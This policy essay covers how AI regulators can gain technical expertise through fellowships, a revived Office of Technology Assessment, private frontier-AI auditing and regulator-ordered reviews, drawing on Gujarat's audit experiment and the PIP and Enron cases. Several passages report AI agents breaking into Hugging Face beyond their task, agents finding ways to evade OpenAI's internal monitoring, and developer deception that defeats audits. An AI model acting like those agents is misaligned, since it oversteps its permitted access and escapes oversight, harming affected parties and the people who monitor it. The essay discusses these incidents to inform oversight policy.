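This law doesn't apply to staff in Congress, which has its own ethics rules, and it wouldn't cover a fellow whose salary comes from a foundation with an interest in AI policy but no stake in the case. New York could handle this more neatly by having DIGIT pay fellows a fixed rate from its levy on large developers, without letting any company or donor choose them.

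### What 2025 did to the government's technology teams

Short postings depend on other staff staying to retain what each fellow learned. In 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F, a federal office that helped agencies build and buy software, and turned the US Digital Service, a similar team, into the cost-cutting US DOGE Service. That February, it dismissed staff on probation or short-term contracts, including some Presidential Innovation Fellows, according to a WIRED report cited by FedScoop. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said in *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration’s Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent* that the government had lost critical institutional knowledge.

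Fellows were easy to dismiss because their contracts gave them little protection, but permanent jobs offered less protection than one might expect. Almost 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees left the government in 2025, and there were never enough fellows to account for most of those departures. Tech Force's 500 recruits amount to about one for every 40 employees who left.

The record since then is better than the critics feared. The Innovation Fellows are back, and the Digital Corps class that finished in 2026 was its largest. The corps had about 70 fellows in its 2024 class, and 71 graduated two years later, which suggests that few left during the upheaval, unless the two counts include different people. So a well-run programme can survive a hostile year. But it can't restore the colleagues from whom a two-year recruit learns most of what there is to know about why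 an office does things a certain way.

An AI regulator can keep some of what its fellows learn by having them write it down. A fellow who works out how to check a developer's computation figure can leave a worked example and the company's replies for the next person to build on. Supervisory judgement, such as knowing whose assurances proved reliable, is harder to record.

### A permanent body: the Office of Technology Assessment

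Congress once had a permanent alternative, the Office of Technology Assessment. It created the office in 1972 to study new technology for its committees, and work started in 1974. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. About 140 permanent staff ran the studies, with outside experts and contractors helping on each one. In two decades the office produced roughly 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. In 1995 a new Republican majority, led in the House by Newt Gingrich, cut off its funding.

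*What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment. Max Moran (not the congressman who is hiring an AI fellow) works at the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. He thinks the office's great merit was that members could learn about a technology from someone other than the industry selling it. The six largest technology companies now employ about 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it could reopen the office just by funding it.

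Unlike a fellowship, the office retained knowledge over time. An analyst who had studied missile defence could notice when a contractor repeated a claim five years later. The office could also train temporary specialists, check their work and keep the results after they left. No single member could determine its conclusions through hiring.

The office had weaknesses that would matter for AI. Major studies often took more than a year, and some reached Congress after the decision they were meant to inform. A study of one frontier model would probably be out of date by the time it appeared. A revived office would do better on questions that change slowly, such as what a safety test can prove, than on the latest release. It would also advise legislators, so it wouldn't review incident reports for New York. GAO, which already has a technology assessment team, could do some of the same work sooner.

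Its closure also shows that permanent status does not guarantee a body's survival. Congress ended it in a single budget, just as the administration ended 18F. But someone has to argue successfully for closing a permanent body, whereas a fellowship ends if nobody renews it.

### Which tasks suit a short posting?

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellowships aren't a long-term solution by themselves and that government needs the capacity permanently. An AI regulator should therefore give fellows projects that have an end point and produce something permanent staff can use without them. A fellow could draft the rule that tells developers which logs to keep after an incident, or build the software that compares reported computation with chip records. Fellows could also collect old system cards with known flaws for staff training, or run a one-off horizontal examination of developers' hacking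 tests.

Specialists on loan can also help in emergencies, provided the regulator has vetted them beforehand. After an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, a specialist on a three-month loan could go through the agents' records while the regular staff dealt with the company and the law. The Toyota inquiry used NASA engineers in this way, without expecting them to stay.

Fellows are poorly suited to monitoring one developer across several models, because that work depends mainly on noticing what has changed since last year. They also shouldn't be relied on for cases that may go to court. If New York's attorney general sued over a false statement about catastrophic risk, the lawsuit could easily outlast a two-year posting, and the fellow who understood the evidence might by then be working for the defendant. Decisions about penalties or closing an investigation should stay with permanent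 officials, who will still be there to answer for them.

A one-year fellowship can end at the wrong time even when the task is modest. A fellow who joined DIGIT when New York's reporting duty begins would read every report for a year, then leave just before the office had to explain them in its first annual account. If DIGIT could afford two fellows at a time, each for two years and starting a year apart, then after the first year it would always have one with at least a year's experience. Even then, neither should be the only person in the office who can read an agent's logs.

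## Can external auditors supply the technical judgement?

A fellow who learns to read one developer's logs takes that skill with her when her posting ends. An audit firm could employ her for ten years, pay her more than a regulator can, and send her to several developers. Governments already rely on accounting firms to check and sign company accounts. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants a similar profession for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes what that profession would do and argues that governments can't do the work alone.

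### What an auditor would check

An auditor in this sense would verify a developer's claims, such as how much computation it used for training, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Both tasks require non-public information. At the end of 2025, almost no outside testing met this definition. Most outside testers had the same access as any customer, ran one-off tests, and needed the companies' goodwill to get more access.

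Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about the company that made it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly copies of an unreleased model, so an accurate audit of ChatGPT that spring could have missed them. A company can also loosen a filter or add a tool the week after the auditor leaves. It can build an unsafe agent from a model that behaved well in conversation, or protect its public service well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal.

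Audits also differ in depth, and the paper sorts them into four "AI Assurance Levels". The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the upper levels were based on an assumption of heavy investment.

| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it would miss | Cost | Possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take more effort to find; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
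| 2 | Months; some access to the model's internals, safety documents and staff | Careless safety work; results picked because they look good | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more | 2026 |
| 3 | Years; full access to models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that also defeats the auditor's monitoring | Several million a year | Perhaps 2027 |
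| 4 | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At the first level, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. They might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An official who has read about elicitation will recognise that the model may still have this ability, even though the tests didn't reveal it. At the second level, auditors might report that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. In either case, the company could truthfully say that it had "passed an independent audit", so the first thing to ask about an audit is its level.

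Brundage and colleagues recommend level one for every frontier developer and say the leading ones should reach level two soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level-one audits. Deeper access can reveal more. In 2026, for example, researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several ways for an agent to avoid it.

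### Private auditors or public examiners?

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for leaving most auditing to private bodies. First, frontier models change quickly and take specialised skill to assess, and most governments struggle to recruit and keep people who have it. Second, governments will already regulate AI, prosecute its developers and use it for national security, so making them the only auditors as well would concentrate a lot of power in one place. Brundage and colleagues still want governments to set minimum standards for auditors, decide who meets them and punish those who are negligent.

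One argument for public examiners is that, if few people can audit a frontier model, private firms have to recruit from the same small group as governments. Higher pay would move those people between employers without creating more of them. AISI's hiring shows that a determined government can compete for them. A public examiner can also have legal power to demand documents, and doesn't depend on the company for future business. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant, where they can observe work on any shift.

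Public examiners also work in the same organisation as the people who make the decisions. Before Fukushima, Japan had public nuclear experts in one body and the officials who needed them in another. A private audit creates a similar gap, because the auditor's notes and doubts stay at the firm while the regulator receives a report.

Private auditing is cheap only at the lower levels. Five level-two audits would cost about $5 million. If a level-three audit cost $5 million a year, auditing five developers would cost $25 million, enough to pay about 80 public supervisors at $300,000 each. Audits deep enough to replace supervisors would cost roughly as much as the supervisors themselves.

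One clear advantage of private firms is that a single audit could serve officials in Illinois, New York and Brussels, while three public teams would have to ask the same engineers the same questions. Without a private auditor, a state office with a handful of staff may get no audit at all. The AI Office has its own specialists and can compel access, so it has less need to outsource its most important examinations.

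Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI models or could sell audits, including Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which is a reason for some caution about its view of government. But the paper also proposes a body with power to strike off bad auditors, which a firm looking for easy business would be unlikely to want.

### Licensed private regulators

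Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private bodies a bigger role. In their proposal for "regulatory markets", the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators compete for customers, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that fails to achieve the results.

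Suppose a government decided that no model on sale may give an untrained person serious help with making a biological weapon. One private regulator might require certain tests before release, while another might require continuous monitoring of users. Unlike auditors, who check companies against rules somebody else wrote, these regulators would write the rules themselves. This is attractive because technical rules can be out of date within months, and officials wouldn't have to keep updating them.

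The weak point is competition, because developers would choose their own regulator, as American banks did. Countrywide, for example, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to stop private regulators from competing on leniency, by measuring whether they achieve the required results. This could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for officials to compare accident rates. Catastrophes are rare, so a lax regulator of frontier AI could go years without one. The government would therefore have to judge the private regulators' methods, which takes much of the technical knowledge that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

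### What companies have promised and what the law requires

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) reports that all six promised to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December, both to monitor the safety of their models. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance.

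A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. The commitment doesn't specify how much access the auditors should have or whether anyone in government will read their reports. It is also voluntary, with no penalty for a company that falls short. Securities law may supply some pressure, as Kupor and his colleagues hope, because a listed company that misled investors about its audit could face lawsuits. But a shallow audit would not expose the company to such lawsuits if the company described it accurately.

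Only Illinois has made audits of frontier developers compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires yearly audits from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws of California and New York, on which Illinois modelled much of its own, have no such requirement, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

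| Where | Does it require an audit of frontier developers? | Who chooses the auditor? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies have promised to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | The company |
| Illinois | Yes, every year from 1 January 2028 | The company |
| California | No, but the state will recognise and register auditors | The company, if it wants an audit |
| Virginia | No, but a legislative commission is studying how to license auditors | Undecided |
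| New York | No, though a bill (the RAISE Act 2.0) would have the state license auditors | Undecided |
| EU | No, but the AI Office can appoint experts to evaluate a model | The Commission |

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the EU's "notified bodies", independent private certifiers that assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as some that recognise faces. Their duties don't cover general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to bring in outside evaluators for the most advanced models, with some exceptions, but evaluating one model is narrower than auditing the company.

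California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. One gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier draft would have helped developers defend themselves in court if a recognised body had certified them. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but isn't conclusive. The other law creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from carrying out audits for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, and a software industry association opposed them. Virginia could consider a licensing bill in early 2027, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by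 the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws.

### What an Illinois audit would cover

An auditor in Illinois must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives more detail in an engrossed version, which one chamber approved before the final law. Under that version, the developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, but can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and take no copies. The lead auditor must sign the report.

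Under that text, the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and public reports, and how good its internal controls are. This resembles the work of a company's ordinary auditors, and it would catch a developer that skipped tests its own framework required. Like New York's penalties, though, it could miss danger thresholds set too high. If a developer released models as quickly as OpenAI released its two Astra models, a yearly audit would also have to cover about six new models at once.

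The state may see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Under the bill, officials who ask for the report get access "with redactions" for trade secrets, security and similar reasons. Another clause keeps any unredacted copy that officials hold out of public records, so the drafters evidently expected them to get some, but the bill gives them no clear right to one. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

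Illinois, California and the accord all let the developer choose and pay its auditor. Economists have tested that arrangement in a field experiment.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has some of the country's most polluted industrial areas. Since 1996 its High Court has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system.

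On paper, the old system had good safeguards. Each audit team needed members with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

The people involved thought the audits were worthless. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, and some auditors and factory managers said a report could cost as little as $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $800, so auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

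The experiment covered all 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to the audit rule, and ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of the factories at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't refuse.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
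- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats earned more. The most accurate half got $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter got $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old system. They had not told the auditors that they might do this, so the results showed how honest ordinary audits were. Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85% as within them. This means that 29% of readings were wrongly reported as within the limits.

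Auditors also seemed to prefer false readings just below the limit, which satisfied the rules without attracting attention. The table shows this for dust, the pollutant that the study describes in most detail. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Share of dust readings just below the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
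| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of dust readings as over the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them, as the 39% in the table shows. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and they reported more honestly when the factory wasn't choosing and paying them. The improvement therefore wasn't simply a matter of better auditors joining the new system.

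About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories in the new system was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). If readings followed a bell curve, that would move an average factory from cleaner than half of the others to cleaner than about 58% of them. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders. About 10% of the factories had lost a utility connection at least once in the year before the study. Honest audits changed behaviour because the factories knew the regulator would act on them.

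This evidence is unusually strong because factories were assigned to the systems at random and the researchers measured the pollution themselves. The four changes were introduced together, though, so the random assignment can't show how much each contributed. Some evidence from outside the random assignment suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own. Short, Toffel and Hugill's study of factory inspections found a similar effect of money in a different setting. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid them than when its customer did. They also reported fewer if they had audited the factory before.

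### Would the same thing happen in AI?

Today's AI auditors are probably more honest than Gujarat's were. Many work at nonprofits that care about safety, and developers that hire auditors voluntarily want a credible opinion, which an auditor known for leniency can't give. If the law makes audits compulsory, some developers will want only the certificate, and new firms will offer it cheaply. Illinois's ban on payment that depends on the result is sensible, but Gujarat's auditors had reason to please the companies that might rehire them even without such payment terms.

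The central fund would be easy to copy. Five audits at level two would cost each of five developers about $1 million a year, or 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. New York could raise the money through its existing levy on large developers if the legislature allowed DIGIT to choose auditors.

Random assignment is harder with five developers and perhaps a dozen capable auditors, since some auditors will have ties to particular companies. A regulator could still choose at random from those without conflicts. Backchecks are a bigger problem because much of an AI audit consists of judgement, such as whether a company's threshold for biological risk is sensible. A regulator can have a second team repeat a test on a saved version of a model, just as a second engineer can measure the same dust with the same instrument. But two honest auditors might disagree about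 the threshold, so a mismatch there would be weak evidence that either had done a bad audit.

### Breast implants and Enron

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP had hired under EU law, approved the company's quality system and visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's founder later told police that staff had hidden the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French health officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports of ruptured implants.

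TÜV Rheinland had been checking PIP's quality system, which looked fine. It didn't test implants or go through the company's purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the law had not required certifiers to do either, or to visit unannounced, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, until a Paris appeal court decided in 2021 that it had. EU law now requires certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

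An AI auditor who checked only whether a developer's procedures matched its framework would be in TÜV Rheinland's position. The equivalent of the silicone invoices would be the cloud company's bills, which could reveal a large training run that the developer hadn't mentioned. An auditor needs suspicion more than scientific knowledge to check invoices against production.

Accounting had its own scandal when Enron, an American energy company that had hidden its debts, collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it, collapsed soon afterwards. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit supervised by the SEC. The board decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine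 them. Three former SEC chairmen also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress rejected the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

The board's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, had gathered too little evidence for the auditor's opinion. These figures overstate the problem, because inspectors pick many audits that look risky, and an audit with too little evidence may still reach the right conclusion. Even so, they suggest that a profession with exams, published standards and a century of experience needs somebody to check its work.

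Inspecting auditors does seem to help. Some countries refused to let the board inspect their accounting firms, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these firms with foreign auditors that the board could inspect. The auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways, but it supports the same conclusion.

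Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI auditors. At level three, the oversight body would see unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself, and the company could not pay for the audit. At the lower levels, the only ones that exist so far, the company could still pay. Brundage and colleagues recommend urgent work on alternatives to company payment. Given the Gujarat evidence, I would change who chooses and pays the auditor now rather than wait for deeper audits, because that change needs no new technology.

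### Reviews that the regulator orders

British financial regulators have used outside experts to review firms for more than 20 years. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a firm by a "skilled person", such as an accountant, lawyer or technology consultant. The authority sets the questions and receives the report. It can approve a reviewer the firm hires or appoint one itself from a panel, and the firm pays in both cases.

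This removes much of the conflict of interest in an ordinary audit, because a reviewer who wants more work has to please the regulator. But it also limits reviews to cases where an official already has a question, so it wouldn't have helped with the ignition switch.

In 2014 the authority appointed Promontory, a consulting firm, to examine how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. Promontory found widespread inappropriate treatment, but took more than two years to report. Despite these findings, the authority concluded in 2018 that it couldn't discipline the managers responsible, largely because it had no power over most of that kind of lending.

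An AI regulator with this power could order a review after an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion without waiting for the next yearly audit. The review would need a short deadline, since several generations of models come out in two years. The AI Office already has a similar power to appoint experts, but DIGIT doesn't.

### What a regulator must know to use an auditor

Setting the scope of an audit takes the most technical knowledge. Suppose DIGIT could order a review of the July 2026 intrusion. If an official asked whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate, the auditor might return a long report saying that it was broadly consistent with industry practice. It would be better to ask for every occasion between May and July when an agent, including any running an unreleased model, used a network or account outside its task, and when any employee first saw a sign of it. The official should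 also ask whether the models on sale still do the same thing. To write that request, the official has to know that companies use models internally, that agents leave logs, and that closing one route doesn't change a model's behaviour. The IAEA's "knowledgeable customer" needs this kind of understanding, but she doesn't have to read the logs herself.

The audit's scope should also specify the assurance level and the evidence that the auditor must gather independently. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after its auditor, EY, couldn't confirm that €1.9 billion existed. For several years EY had reportedly relied on documents that came through a trustee instead of asking the bank in Singapore directly. The SEC had made much the same mistake with Madoff. An official needs no technical training to require independent confirmation.

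A regulator can judge an auditor's competence partly by asking who will do the work and what they have found before. An auditor that has never given a client bad news has either been lucky or isn't looking hard. Price is another clue that needs no technical knowledge. If a firm offers a level-two audit for $100,000, when Brundage and colleagues put the cost at $1 million or more, it is probably planning to skip some of the measurements, as Gujarat's auditors did. For a stricter test, the regulator could give candidates an old model with a known dangerous ability and see whether they detect that ability. Specialists would have to design the test, but the regulator could use it many times.

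Once the audit is done, the regulator needs somebody else to repeat part of it. Suppose a report contains 40 results that another team could reproduce, and four of them are wrong. If the regulator picks eight at random, the chance that it picks none of the four is:

**(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.39**

Repeating a sample of the auditor's tests would catch at least one wrong result 61% of the time, and repeating 16 would raise that to 88%. Even the lower figure gives an auditor who expects another audit next year good reason to be careful. The official has to choose the sample herself after the report is finished, and must tell the developer in advance to keep the version of the model that the auditor tested. She still needs a specialist to run the tests and judge whether a difference is a serious error or chance. One or two specialists could do this for several developers,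 whereas a Federal Reserve team for a single large bank has 15 to 20 people.

Auditors word their findings cautiously, and an official still has to act on them. "Material deviation from the framework" might mean that a form was late, or that the company released a model that had failed a hacking test. The official should ask what could go wrong as a result, whether the deviation could happen again, and who will confirm that it has been fixed. If a developer refuses the auditor access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as accountants do, and the official should do the same. Officials should be equally suspicious of redactions. The Illinois bill requires a developer to describe the kind of information it has removed and why, so an official can at least notice if every passage about unreleased models is missing.

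Auditors therefore reduce the regulator's technical work much more than they reduce what its officials need to understand. Nobody at the regulator has to spend months testing a model, but the case lead still has to ask the questions that a good reader of system cards would ask, now about both the developer and the auditor. Some of the new knowledge is about contracts, sampling and conflicts of interest, which financial supervisors already know well. DIGIT's parent department has spent years reading other people's audits of banks, so its staff may find this part of the job easier than an engineer would.
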